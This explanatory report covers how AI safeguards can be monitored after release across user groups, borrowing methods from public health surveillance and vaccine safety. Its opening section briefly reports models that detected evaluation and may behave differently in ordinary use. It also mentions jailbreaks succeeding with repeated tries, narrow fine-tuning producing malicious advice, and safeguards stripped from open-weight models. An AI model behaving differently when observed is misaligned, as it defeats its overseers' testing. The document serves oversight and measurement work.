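# Monitoring AI safeguards after release across user groups

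## What safeguards are and what it means to monitor them

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from an AI product. Developers train some safeguards into the model and build others into the software around it. A safeguard has acted when a chatbot declines to explain how to make a bomb, or answers a message about suicide with a crisis line number. A safeguard fails if it does not act when it should, or acts when it should not, such as when a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse the lethal dose of a common painkiller.

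Companies test safeguards before release, but in controlled settings, and a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) also cite models that detected they were being evaluated, and such models may behave differently in ordinary use. Safeguards therefore also need monitoring, which means measuring how a product behaves once people are using it.

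How well a safeguard works can depend on who is using the model. A user group is a set of users who share a trait that may affect a safeguard's performance, such as age, language or health. The deployment context can matter just as much. This is the setting in which people use the model, such as a consumer app, a very long conversation or another company's product. Suppose a filter should catch 1,000 messages a day, 900 from adults and 100 from teenagers, and it catches 90% of each. If its rate for teenagers drops to 30%, the overall rate falls only from 90% to 84%. Someone who monitors only the overall rate would see a small drop, even though the filter now misses 70% of the teenagers' messages it should catch.

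### The layers of a current product

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes "defence-in-depth", a strategy of layering safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

The innermost layer of safeguards is the model's training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. A chatbot trained this way will usually refuse to give a nerve gas recipe, even without other safeguards. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "self-harm" or "harmless", form a layer around the model. An input classifier can stop a sexual message in a homework app before the model receives it. An output classifier checks the model's answer and can cut off a reply that has begun to list steps for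 poisoning someone.

Some products also route conversations between models. When someone writes that they do not want to wake up tomorrow, the software can switch the conversation to a model that the developer has trained more carefully for distress. Account measures last beyond one conversation. A user who seems to be fourteen might get a version without romantic role-play, and one who keeps asking for fake bank emails might lose access. Alerts notify another person, such as a parent whose child's messages suggest a crisis.

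If two layers of safeguards each miss 10% of harmful messages and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But independence is a strong assumption. A developer who trains the model and the classifier on mostly English text should expect both to miss the same harmful messages in Swahili, so the second layer adds little protection for Swahili speakers. Attackers can also deliberately make layers fail together. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several at once.

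### How safeguards come to fail after release

The most obvious cause of a safeguard failing after release is a change in the model. Providers retrain and replace models, and customers adapt them, sometimes with effects far from what they intended. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them, meaning trained them further on a narrow set of examples, to write insecure code. Anyone who knows when the new version went live can compare the weeks before and after, but a company that builds on another firm's model may not know that date.

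The users can also change while the model stays the same. A product built for programmers may become popular with lonely teenagers or launch in a new country, and the filter then receives messages that nobody considered when tuning it. Statisticians call it drift when incoming data move away from the data used in testing, and Rao and colleagues list detecting it among the barriers to monitoring. Drift may be gradual, which leaves no clear before and after periods to compare.

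Some people learn to get round safeguards. A jailbreak is a wording or trick that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. In the next edition of the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe attackers and developers continually responding to each other, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. One crowdsourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025 show that prompt injections (inputs built to circumvent safeguards) had been succeeding less often, but that an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The first people to use a new trick are few and unusual, so the overall failure rate barely changes until the trick spreads.

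Finally, a safeguard may never have worked for some group. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little training data, many of them languages of the Global South. This failure is the hardest to spot on a chart because the figures don't change. If a provider uses its own past figures as the baseline, the rate it expects if nothing has changed, the baseline already includes the failure. To find it, the provider has to compare one group with another or with an outside standard.

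### What a provider can see

The provider of a consumer chatbot has a good deal of evidence, including conversation logs, as far as its privacy rules let it keep and read them. It also has flags from its classifiers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and complaints to its support staff.

These samples are all skewed. A classifier flags only what it was trained to recognise, so a fall in flags may mean less harm, or a new form of harm that the classifier misses. Ratings come only from people who choose to give them, and a frightened thirteen-year-old is unlikely to fill in a feedback form. One participant in NIST's workshops expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from unhappy people. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, people may not report at all if reporting is a burden or if they do not know that they can.

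The largest gap in conversation logs is what happens after the conversation ends. A log can record that a user asked about overdoses and received a helpline number, but not whether the user called. Even the meaning of a request can be unclear from the text. The developers of Clio, a tool the AI company Anthropic uses to study patterns across many conversations, acknowledge that they cannot definitively determine what a user intended.

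A provider also has little or no view of open-weight copies. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer receives no logs and cannot recall the model. Users can also remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that users could undo techniques for suppressing dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples.

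Business customers, such as hospitals and tutoring companies, may also use a model under contracts that keep their users' data from the developer. The developer then learns how those people use the model only if the customer monitors them and passes the information on, and Rao and colleagues note that privacy commitments may forbid that. Tutoring companies serve many children, so the missing data may be about the group a developer most needs to check.

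### Passive, active, sentinel and syndromic surveillance

Epidemiologists have long faced a similar problem, because they learn of an illness only if the patient notices it, seeks care and gets a diagnosis, and someone then files a report. They address it through surveillance, which *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* defines as the ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, interpretation and dissemination of health data for use in public health action. Much of the vocabulary that follows comes from these 2001 guidelines, which German, Lee and colleagues wrote for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

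In passive surveillance, the authorities wait for people or institutions to report cases. Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are the AI equivalent. In active surveillance, staff look for cases systematically in a defined population. Vermont used both at once. Its existing passive system took in unsolicited reports of notifiable diseases, while a health department employee telephoned a random sample of doctors' practices every week to ask for reports. An AI provider can conduct active surveillance by reviewing a random sample of conversations or by having evaluators use test accounts to pose as members of a user group.

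Active monitoring costs more than passive monitoring, but it need not be expensive. In Kentucky in 1983, health officials spent $3,764 on staff and $535 on telephone calls to ask for reports of hepatitis A. They found nine more cases than the passive system would have, and prevented an estimated seven infections by treating those patients' contacts.

Sentinel surveillance monitors only a few sites or groups, chosen because they may show a problem early. According to *Surveillance*, a teaching text from Oregon State University, officials usually choose it when they need high-quality data that passive reports cannot supply and do not have the money to look everywhere. The World Health Organization's training module *How to conduct effective vaccine-preventable diseases case-based surveillance* (2017) recommends sentinel data for trends and detail but warns that they rarely represent the whole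 population. A cluster of bad conversations in one school's tutoring app therefore does not show how common such conversations are in other schools. It is a signal, meaning a departure from what was expected that calls for investigation but does not yet prove harm.

Syndromic surveillance tracks symptoms before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. The American College of Preventive Medicine's *Overview of Public Health Surveillance* associates it with early detection. A provider that counts conversations with signs of mania is doing something similar, because it is counting apparent symptoms in people no doctor has examined.

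Whichever method officials choose, a clinic that sends no report may have had no cases, or it may have stopped reporting. WHO describes a way to tell the difference, called "zero reporting", in which every site reports on schedule even when it has found nothing. An AI developer could ask its business customers to do the same, because a lack of reports from them is equally ambiguous.

### How public health judges a surveillance system

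German and colleagues list nine attributes for evaluating a surveillance system. The five most relevant to AI safeguards are sensitivity, positive predictive value, timeliness, representativeness and acceptability. The other four (simplicity, flexibility, data quality and stability) concern how well the system runs.

The first two come from a simple count. Let A be the true cases that the system reports, B the reports that turn out not to be cases, and C the true cases that it misses. Then

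sensitivity = A / (A + C)

positive predictive value = A / (A + B)

If a detector flags 50 conversations and reviewers confirm 40 of them, its positive predictive value is 80%. If a separate search finds another 60 true cases that the detector missed, its sensitivity is 40%. Machine learning researchers call these measures precision and recall.

Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure, because nobody can count C from inside the system. Evaluators need outside evidence, such as medical records in public health or an independent sample of conversations in AI. A system with low sensitivity can still show trends if its sensitivity stays about the same, but often it doesn't. Publicity about a disease, or a new test for it, can raise the number of reports without any rise in illness, and German and colleagues note that checking for such artefacts is often an early step in an outbreak investigation.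 Similarly, when an AI provider installs a better classifier, the number of flagged conversations can rise without any rise in the behaviour it detects.

Positive predictive value depends partly on specificity, the share of non-cases that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. It also depends on prevalence, the share of people or conversations with the condition, so the same detector's positive predictive value falls as the condition becomes rarer. A low value wastes investigators' time and can cause a "pseudo-outbreak", an apparent epidemic produced by the surveillance system.

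Timeliness is the delay between the start of a problem and its detection. One evaluation of surveillance for *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, found that officials typically learned of a case 11 days after the first symptoms, long enough for the infection to pass to a second person and then a third. In a comparison that German and colleagues cite, active surveillance, which involves more searching for cases, had higher sensitivity than passive surveillance but was no faster.

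A representative monitoring system accurately describes how cases are distributed over time, by place and among kinds of people. Evaluating representativeness can reveal subgroups that the system misses entirely. Officials can also misjudge who is at risk if some groups report cases more readily than others. For example, if English-speaking parents complain more often than Spanish-speaking ones, a provider might look for the fault in English conversations and not check the Spanish ones.

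Acceptability is the willingness of people and organisations to take part. It depends on how much time reporting takes, whether participants trust the system to protect privacy, and whether anyone responds to their reports. Improving one attribute can worsen another. A provider that lowers a classifier's threshold to catch more cases will often get more false alarms. If it also asks users to explain themselves after every flag, some will leave or choose their words more carefully. The right balance depends on the harm. If a missed case could lead to a death, a provider has good reason to accept many false alarms, as long as its response to each one is mild.

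### What NIST found missing

AI has no equally settled guidelines. NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is an attempt to survey the field. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 participants at the third. These figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of more than 250. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into themes.

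They arrived at six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers the system's quality and transparency for its users. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers laws and other rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers wider effects on human flourishing.

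The scheme has no separate category for user groups, and the gaps that concern them appear under several others. Under human factors, Rao and colleagues record a lack of insight into who is using a system. One participant wanted to know whether the users were "children, elder care, doctors, offices", since the stakes depend on the answer. Under large-scale impacts, another asked how to tell whether certain groups were suffering a disproportionate share of adverse events. Participants also wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for action, and they had few reliably labelled examples for checking a model's answers.

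Some of these gaps are hard to close without creating another. To learn whether a safeguard fails for teenagers, a provider has to know which users are teenagers, and collecting that information intrudes on their privacy. Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they rely heavily on news coverage, and when harm is spread thinly over thousands of people, each person's case may be too minor to be recorded as an incident.

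The report lists what practitioners find difficult. NIST did not record the workshops, and the quotations come from notes. Nobody measured how often a monitoring system misses a failure or how late it catches one. Such measurements have to come from particular cases. An account of each case needs to establish who gave the first signal, how soon it came after the trouble began, how reliable it was, and who was missed.

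## Sentinel clinics and where to look first for an outbreak

Sentinel surveillance is a good first case because epidemiologists have measured how much warning it gives. It usually detects outbreaks a few days or weeks before other sources do, but sometimes no earlier, and a badly designed network can produce false alarms that look like early warnings.

### How a sentinel network works

Madagascar set up a sentinel network in March 2007, after an outbreak in the Indian Ocean of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Until then, the country's health centres had reported once a month on paper. *Sentinel surveillance system for early outbreak detection in Madagascar* (Randrianasolo, Raoelina and colleagues, 2010) describes how the health ministry and the Institut Pasteur in Madagascar built the network.

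The team first looked for centres in each of the island's climate zones that had at least two doctors, mobile phone coverage and staff willing to take part without pay. It approached more than three centres in each town before picking one. By the end of 2008 it had 13 centres, all urban, which covered about 3% of the population.

The team also needed case definitions, which are fixed rules for what doctors should count. Most regions had no diagnostic laboratory, so the rules relied mainly on symptoms. An influenza-like illness, for example, was a temperature above 37.5°C with a cough and a sore throat. A dengue-like illness was a fever with at least two other symptoms, such as headache, joint pain or a rash, but no respiratory symptoms.

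Doctors were to give every patient with a fever a rapid malaria test, and they texted their counts to the institute each weekday. If a centre's figures had not arrived by 8 a.m., staff phoned to ask for them. The institute received 89% of the data within 24 hours, and the texts cost each centre less than a dollar a month.

Nobody had collected daily figures before, so the network had no baseline, and an epidemiologist looked at the graphs every day and judged by eye whether a peak was unusual. By December 2008 this had led to investigations of ten fever clusters that the older system had not detected, and the network had confirmed five outbreaks. In two of the five, dengue-like cases rose as a share of fevers but the overall level of fever did not rise, so a network that counted only fevers could have missed them. Randrianasolo and colleagues caution that the time needed to investigate a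 signal may cancel out the time gained by receiving it quickly.

With a year of past data, officials can calculate a baseline. Chan, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Approaching precision public health by automated syndromic surveillance in communities*, did this for 58 clinics and eight community hospitals in Taipei, whose computers sent in daily counts of diagnoses. Their model predicts each day's count from the day of the week, public holidays, the weather, air pollution and the number of clinics reporting. Without that last item, a day on which many clinics were closed would look like a drop in illness. The model then compares the actual count with the prediction:

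R = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

The system raises an alarm when R is above 1.96. If the model predicts 200 cases of influenza-like illness with a standard deviation of 25, a count of 240 gives R = 1.6 and no alarm, while 260 gives R = 2.4 and an alarm. When nothing has changed, R still exceeds 1.96 by chance on about 2.5% of days, or nine days a year. The Taipei system collects data on 23 groups of illnesses, so applying this rule to all of them would produce about 210 false alarms a year. Vaccine safety monitors use sequential tests to control the errors from checking data repeatedly.

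Data from the Taipei clinics signalled outbreaks before the epidemic periods began in Taiwan's national outpatient data. Part of that lead may be due to the clinics' figures being daily and the national ones weekly. A rise that began on a Sunday could appear in the clinic data that day but in the national data only on the following Saturday.

### Early alarms and false alarms in a simulated epidemic

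In a real epidemic, nobody knows exactly when transmission began to rise, which makes it hard to tell an early alarm from a false one. Toh, Runge and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Design of effective outpatient sentinel surveillance for COVID-19 decision-making* by simulating an epidemic. Their model, fitted to data from Chicago, moves people between states such as susceptible, mildly ill and in hospital, with some random variation. They raised the transmission rate by 18%, 36% or 54% on a set date and recorded when each source of data triggered an alarm.

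Toh and colleagues compared hospital admissions and the number of occupied beds with sentinel cases, meaning people who came to an outpatient testing site within four days of their first symptoms. They also varied the sampling effort, the share of all new mild cases that the sites captured, from 5% to 100%. For admissions and sentinel cases, the alarm went off when the estimated reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, stayed above 1.05 for five days in a row. They ran each combination of conditions 500 times, for 31,500 simulations in all.

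In simulations of a population of 2.5 million, sentinel sites that captured at least 10% of mild cases triggered the alarm before hospital admissions did. The median lead was 2 to 5 days for the smallest rise in transmission and 6 days for the larger ones. When sites captured only 5% of mild cases, the lead looked even longer, mainly because of false alarms, which occurred in 27 to 28% of simulations. An alarm that went off before transmission rose was counted as a very early one, so comparing only lead times would favor the least reliable version of the system. At 10%, false alarms fell to 8 to 9%, compared with 17 to 18% for alarms based on hospital admissions.

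Population size also mattered. With 5 million people, even 5% sampling gave false alarms in only 1 to 2% of simulations. With 1.25 million, 20% sampling gave false alarms in 7% of simulations, and the median lead over hospital admissions disappeared. Toh and colleagues conclude that a measure with fewer than about 50 cases a day can be too erratic to guide decisions. An AI provider monitoring a small user group would face the same problem, because chance affects small counts more.

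The lead also depends on the assumed delays. People develop symptoms before they need a hospital bed, and in the model sentinel data took 3 days to arrive and hospital data took 5. Sentinel data could therefore show transmission as it was 8 days earlier, and hospital data as it was 16 days earlier. Toh and colleagues estimate that faster hospital reporting could shrink the gap between them to 5 days. The lead grew by a day or two when transmission rose among people under 40 two weeks before it rose among older people, since younger people are less likely to need hospital care.

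Acting on sentinel data also prevented more deaths per extra day of restrictions. For the 36% rise, it prevented 26.5 deaths per extra day with at least 20% sampling, compared with 23.1 when using hospital admissions. But when Toh and colleagues removed the simulations with false alarms, hospital admissions did as well or slightly better on this measure. Much of the sentinel data's advantage therefore came from avoiding unnecessary restrictions, although the earlier alarms still saved more lives in total.

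### What sentinel sites detected in Puerto Rico

Results from real epidemics were less consistent. Since 2012, a sentinel network in Puerto Rico has offered tests to patients with fever at a few hospitals and a clinic. It enrols about 80 people a week and tests them all for a standard set of viruses, whatever their doctor suspects. The island's passive system mostly depends on doctors to suspect a disease and order the test. *Utility of sentinel surveillance as an early warning system for emerging pathogens* (Hernandez-Romieu, Madewell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two systems' weekly counts from 2012 to 2023.

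They shifted the sentinel counts forwards and backwards by up to 12 weeks to find the shift that best matched the passive counts. They then calculated which other shifts matched about equally well, given the randomness in the data.

| Epidemic | Best match for the sentinel counts | Shifts that matched about equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Zika, 2016–2017 | 4 weeks ahead | 0 to 8 weeks ahead |
| Epidemic dengue, 2012–2014 | 0 to 1 week ahead | 0 to 3 weeks ahead |
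| COVID-19 before Omicron | 0 to 1 week ahead | 0 to 2 weeks ahead |
| COVID-19, Omicron | Same week | 1 week behind to 1 week ahead |
| Chikungunya, 2014–2015 | 2 weeks behind | 0 to 2 weeks behind |

Hernandez-Romieu and colleagues report that the sentinel network led the passive system by "up to" eight weeks for Zika, but the range starts at zero, so the data are also consistent with no lead. Between epidemics, dengue counts in the two systems matched poorly at every time shift tested. The comparison leaves out the network's advantage in testing speed, because both sets of counts are arranged by the week patients fell ill and don't show how soon officials learned of the cases. For Zika, the median time from taking a sample to running the main laboratory test was 4 days in the sentinel network and 14 in the passive system.

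The network probably gave no early warning of chikungunya because of where its sites were. At the time it operated mainly around Ponce, in the south, while chikungunya was most intense around San Juan and in the north-east. By the time COVID-19 arrived, it had added a hospital in San Juan. Animal sentinels have had similar trouble. US health officials regularly test caged chickens for antibodies to West Nile virus, but in some areas the chickens tested positive only after people had begun to fall ill, according to *Searching for the proverbial needle in a haystack*, a review of mosquito-borne virus surveillance. *Lumpy skin disease*, a report on a cattle virus, warns that sentinel animals may be in the wrong places when the geography of the risk is poorly understood.

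A small network can also run out of capacity. During the Omicron wave, the Puerto Rico sites never recorded more than 53 cases in a week, so their counts could not show how large the wave was. The sites cost about $700,000 a year to run.

### The chance of catching an outbreak

A network's chance of detecting a new outbreak in time can be calculated. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, give a formula, which they apply mostly to farm animals:

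surveillance sensitivity = population coverage × temporal coverage × detection sensitivity

Population coverage is the probability that the first affected farm is part of the system. Temporal coverage is the probability that someone examines a farm in the system within the target time. If the target is 7 days and examinations take place every 28 days, temporal coverage is 25%. Detection sensitivity is the probability that the examination finds the disease. Multiplying these three probabilities gives the probability of detecting an outbreak on the first affected farm within the target time.

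| Method | Population coverage | Temporal coverage | Detection sensitivity | Surveillance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers report sick cattle | 98% | 99% | 63% | 61% |
| Software analyses records from every pig barn | 100% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Weekly survey of 100 poultry barns | 0.043% | 71% | 95% | 0.029% |
| Ten randomly placed sentinel cattle farms | 0.98% | 100% | 95% | 0.93% |

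These figures are illustrative, and some come from the general impressions of veterinarians at a workshop. The four methods also deal with different diseases. Still, the figures show how much coverage matters. The sentinel farms use a far more sensitive examination than the farmers do, but they make up only ten of the country's 1,020 farms, so they would miss more than 99% of first outbreaks. The farmers' weakest step is calling a veterinarian, which workshop participants thought farmers would do 70% of the time. A complaints button in a chatbot has a similar weakness, because nearly every user can press it but many won't.

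Placing the sentinels where the risk is highest helps enormously. In the same example, a disease is ten times as likely to enter through a border zone of 20 farms as through the rest of the country. If officials put five of the ten sentinel sites in that zone, they cover a quarter of its farms, and the combined sensitivity rises from 0.93% to 22%:

(10/11 × 25% × 95%) + (1/11 × 0.5% × 95%) ≈ 22%

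This depends on knowing where the risk is. If the disease enters outside the border zone, the chance of detecting it on the first farm is less than 0.5%.

The odds improve as an outbreak spreads. If a system has a probability s of detecting the disease on any one affected farm, its chance of detecting it on at least one of n affected farms is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For the randomly placed sentinels, s is 0.93%, so the disease would have to reach about 100 farms before they had a 61% chance of detecting it. Farmer reports have that chance at the first infected farm. Sentinels are therefore suited to widespread problems and are likely to miss rare local ones. Similarly, an AI provider that reviews a random 1% of conversations will probably find a failure that affects thousands of them, but will almost certainly miss one that has affected a single user.

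### Friends as sensors

Officials can also choose sentinels by their social connections. An infection that passes from person to person tends to reach people with many contacts early, but mapping everyone's contacts is rarely practical. Christakis and Fowler (2010) tested a shortcut in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*. They asked randomly chosen people to name their friends and then monitored the friends.

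This works because popular people are more likely to be named. If people in a population have μ friends on average, and the variance in the number of friends is σ², then the friends of randomly chosen people have on average

μ + σ²/μ

friends. Suppose half the population has 2 friends and the other half has 10. The average is 6 and the variance is 16, so the named friends have an average of about 8.7.

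Christakis and Fowler followed 744 Harvard undergraduates during the influenza season of autumn 2009. They chose 319 at random, and the other 425 were friends whom those students had named. The epidemic among the friends, as measured by diagnoses from the university's health service, ran 13.9 days ahead of the random group (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6 days). When they repeated the analysis using only the data available up to each day, the friends' lead became statistically significant on day 16, which was 46 days before the peak. Students' own ratings of their popularity gave no significant lead.

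The lead was much shorter, 3.2 days, when measured by the symptoms students reported themselves. Only 8% of the students, about 60 people, received a diagnosis, while 32% reported influenza symptoms. A diagnosis also requires a visit to the health service. If students with many friends tend to seek care sooner, part of the two-week lead reflects how quickly they saw a doctor rather than how early they caught the virus.

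Later work supports the method but shows its limits. *Efficient detection of contagious outbreaks in massive metropolitan encounter networks* (2014) reports that it worked consistently in a city-wide network built from public transport fare records. But *Predicting and containing epidemic risk using on-line friendship networks* finds that friendships are a much poorer guide to who will be infected than records of who met whom.

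### Why a group may signal early

A group may give an early signal because its members are more exposed to a hazard, because they are more susceptible to it, or because someone is observing them more closely. Well-connected students are more exposed to influenza. *Sentinels tracking viruses in various ecosystems* (Blondet, Mouanda Sounda and colleagues, 2025) cites the classic example of the canaries that miners used to detect carbon monoxide. The birds breathed the same air as the miners but were more susceptible to the gas. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease* also notes that greater exposure or susceptibility could make detection earlier. The patients in Puerto Rico's network may have been no more exposed or susceptible than anyone else, but staff tested them systematically.

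These reasons apply differently to software, because when a company updates a model for everyone at once, nobody catches the fault from someone else. *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks* (Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes contagion, in which a message passes from person to person, from broadcast, in which everyone is equally likely to receive it whatever their position in the network. A faulty update is a broadcast, so having many friends should not by itself make anyone encounter the fault sooner.

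Some users can pick up a new behavior earlier just because they use the product more. Garcia-Herranz and colleagues studied hashtags on Twitter and found that the accounts randomly chosen users followed adopted popular hashtags about 7 days before those users did. But the followed accounts also posted more, averaging 154 tweets in six months compared with 55. To test whether activity alone could explain the lead, the researchers randomly shuffled the times of the tweets, which removed any contagion but preserved how often each person posted. For about a third of the hashtags they tested this way, the real lead was no greater than activity alone could explain.

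Heavy users of a chatbot tend to encounter faults sooner because they have more conversations. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000. A hundred people who each have 20 conversations a day will encounter it about twice a day, while a hundred people who each have one will encounter it about once every ten days. Contact between users can also matter when they share something that causes a failure, such as a new jailbreak. If a company releases an update in stages, the first users to receive it are also exposed sooner to any faults it contains.

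User groups can be more susceptible to safeguard failures in two ways. A safeguard may fail more often for one group, such as speakers of a language that its developers barely tested. The same failure may also do more harm to some people than to others. For example, bad advice to stop taking lithium is dangerous mainly to people who take it.

A group for which a safeguard fails more often can give an early signal even if the fault reaches everyone on the same day. Suppose a filter should catch 100,000 messages a day, 1,000 of them from one group, and normally misses 1%. An update then raises the miss rate for that group to 3%. The group's daily misses rise from 10 to 30, but total misses rise only from 1,000 to 1,020. If misses occur independently, the group's count is more than six standard deviations above its baseline, while the total is about 0.6 above, which is under the Taipei alarm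 threshold of 1.96. By counting the group separately, the provider could detect on the first day a problem that it might not notice for weeks from the total alone. If the group sent only 10 such messages a day, however, the provider would expect about one miss every three days even after the update and would have to wait much longer for a clear signal.

Closer observation is the easiest of these advantages for a provider to create, because it does not depend on the users. Test accounts that evaluators run on a schedule are the nearest AI equivalent to the sentinel chickens. But closer observation can make a safeguard seem to fail more often for a group than it does. A provider that reviews ten times as many conversations from teenagers as from adults will find about ten times as many failures among teenagers, even if the safeguard works equally well for both. It therefore has to compare failures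 per conversation reviewed.

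## Vaccine safety and the statistics of an early warning

Vaccine regulators often have to judge whether a handful of illnesses among more than a million recipients is a coincidence. Their statistical tests need little more than counts, so an AI provider can apply them to safeguard failures. Vaccine cases are also useful because later studies have often established whether the first signal reflected a real risk.

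### How fifteen reports stopped a vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, and in the 1990s it put about 50,000 of them in US hospitals each year. On 31 August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield, the country's first vaccine against it. The one concern left from the trials was intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed it, compared with one of 4,633 controls. The difference was not statistically significant.

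The trials were too small to settle the question. These counts pool 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, but CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield itself before licensing. CDC later put the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. At one per 10,000, a trial of 7,000 infants would produce 0.7 extra cases on average, and about half of such trials would produce none. The five trial cases also followed second or third doses, while most of the risk was later found to follow the first. The makers of later rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants, which the FDA's Sentinel Initiative considers enough to detect a risk of RotaShield's size.

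The manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect, and CDC's advisory committee on immunisation asked for surveillance. Reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a passive system that CDC and the FDA run together. Anyone can report an illness after a vaccination, but few people do. According to CDC, VAERS received 128,717 reports from 1991 to 2001, while the country used more than 1.9 billion doses. That is about one report per 15,000 doses.

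VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. In the previous eight years, it had received four for all other vaccines, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004). Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) write in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* that they began investigating on 27 May 1999, after nine reports. By early July there were 15 reports.

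Some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, so CDC calculated how many would do so by chance in the week after a dose. Hospital records from New York gave a baseline of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year, and the manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses:

1,500,000 × 7/365 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15 cases

Of the 15 infants in the reports, 12 had fallen ill within a week of a dose. That raw count was no higher than expected, but CDC was still concerned because VAERS misses many cases, so more than 12 infants had probably fallen ill that soon after a dose. The timing was also suspicious. If the illnesses were coincidences, about as many should have begun in the fifth week after a dose as in the first. But a doctor is more likely to suspect a vaccine given four days ago than one given two months ago, so some clustering in the reports would be likely even with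 a harmless vaccine.

CDC therefore turned to hospital records, which did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, based on a single infant, compared with 45 among infants who had never received the vaccine. After adjustment for age, the relative risk was 5.7 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 50). In Minnesota the rate was 292, based on three infants. Neither result was conclusive, but both were consistent with the VAERS reports.

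On 16 July 1999, about seven months after the first of these reports, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so infants would lose little protection during a pause. By the same reasoning, an AI provider might send more conversations to a stricter model for a few weeks on evidence that would not justify a permanent change.

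CDC reported that two larger studies then confirmed the link. One compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who had not, across 19 states. It found that the risk 3 to 7 days after the first dose was 37 times the risk without the vaccine (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 110.1). The other followed 463,277 children, including 56,253 who had received RotaShield, and found a 30-fold increase over the same days (8.8 to 104.9). The extra risk was only one case per 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated, because intussusception is rare and the dangerous period was short.

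The advisory committee withdrew its recommendation on 22 October 1999. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* adds that the decision might not suit other countries, since rotavirus does far more harm in some of them.

### Comparing reports with one another

VAERS does not record how many people received each vaccine, so it cannot give the rate of an illness among them. Disproportionality analysis avoids this problem by asking whether an illness makes up a larger share of the reports for one vaccine than of the reports for others. Banks, Woo and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing data mining methods on the VAERS database*, describe a simple version, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose the reports for a new vaccine and for all other vaccines divide as follows:

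| | Bowel obstruction | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other vaccines | c = 90 | d = 8,910 | 9,000 |

The ratio is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (12/200) / (90/9,000) = 6

Bowel obstruction's share of reports is therefore six times as high for the new vaccine as for the others. This calculation does not require the number of doses, so an AI developer that does not know how many people use each product built on its model could compare complaints in the same way. If 6% of complaints about a tutoring app concern sexual content, compared with 1% of complaints about other customers' products, the developer has reason to investigate the app.

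A ratio based on very few reports can be large by chance. If an event has been reported with only one vaccine, c is zero and the PRR is infinite. Banks and colleagues found 175 infinite ratios in VAERS, and 146 of them were based on a single report. A common remedy is to require at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, roughly the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The example above passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 40. In VAERS, 1,596 combinations of vaccine and event passed, far too many to treat each one as a danger.

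Another remedy is empirical Bayesian analysis, which pulls ratios based on few reports towards the average. In a retrospective test on the VAERS data, this method detected the RotaShield signal in February 1999, when there were only four reports and three months before the investigation began. But the researchers already knew which side effect they were looking for, and a regulator at the time would have had to pick it out from the method's other signals. The methods also rank signals differently. When Banks and colleagues compared the top 100 combinations from each of three methods, any two lists shared between 42 and 67.

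Under-reporting distorts the PRR only if it affects some kinds of report more than others. If people report only half of all events after the new vaccine, a and b both fall by half and the ratio stays at 6. But people are more likely to report serious events. Banks and colleagues note that VAERS receives reports of most cases of paralytic polio after the oral polio vaccine but of only a small minority of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

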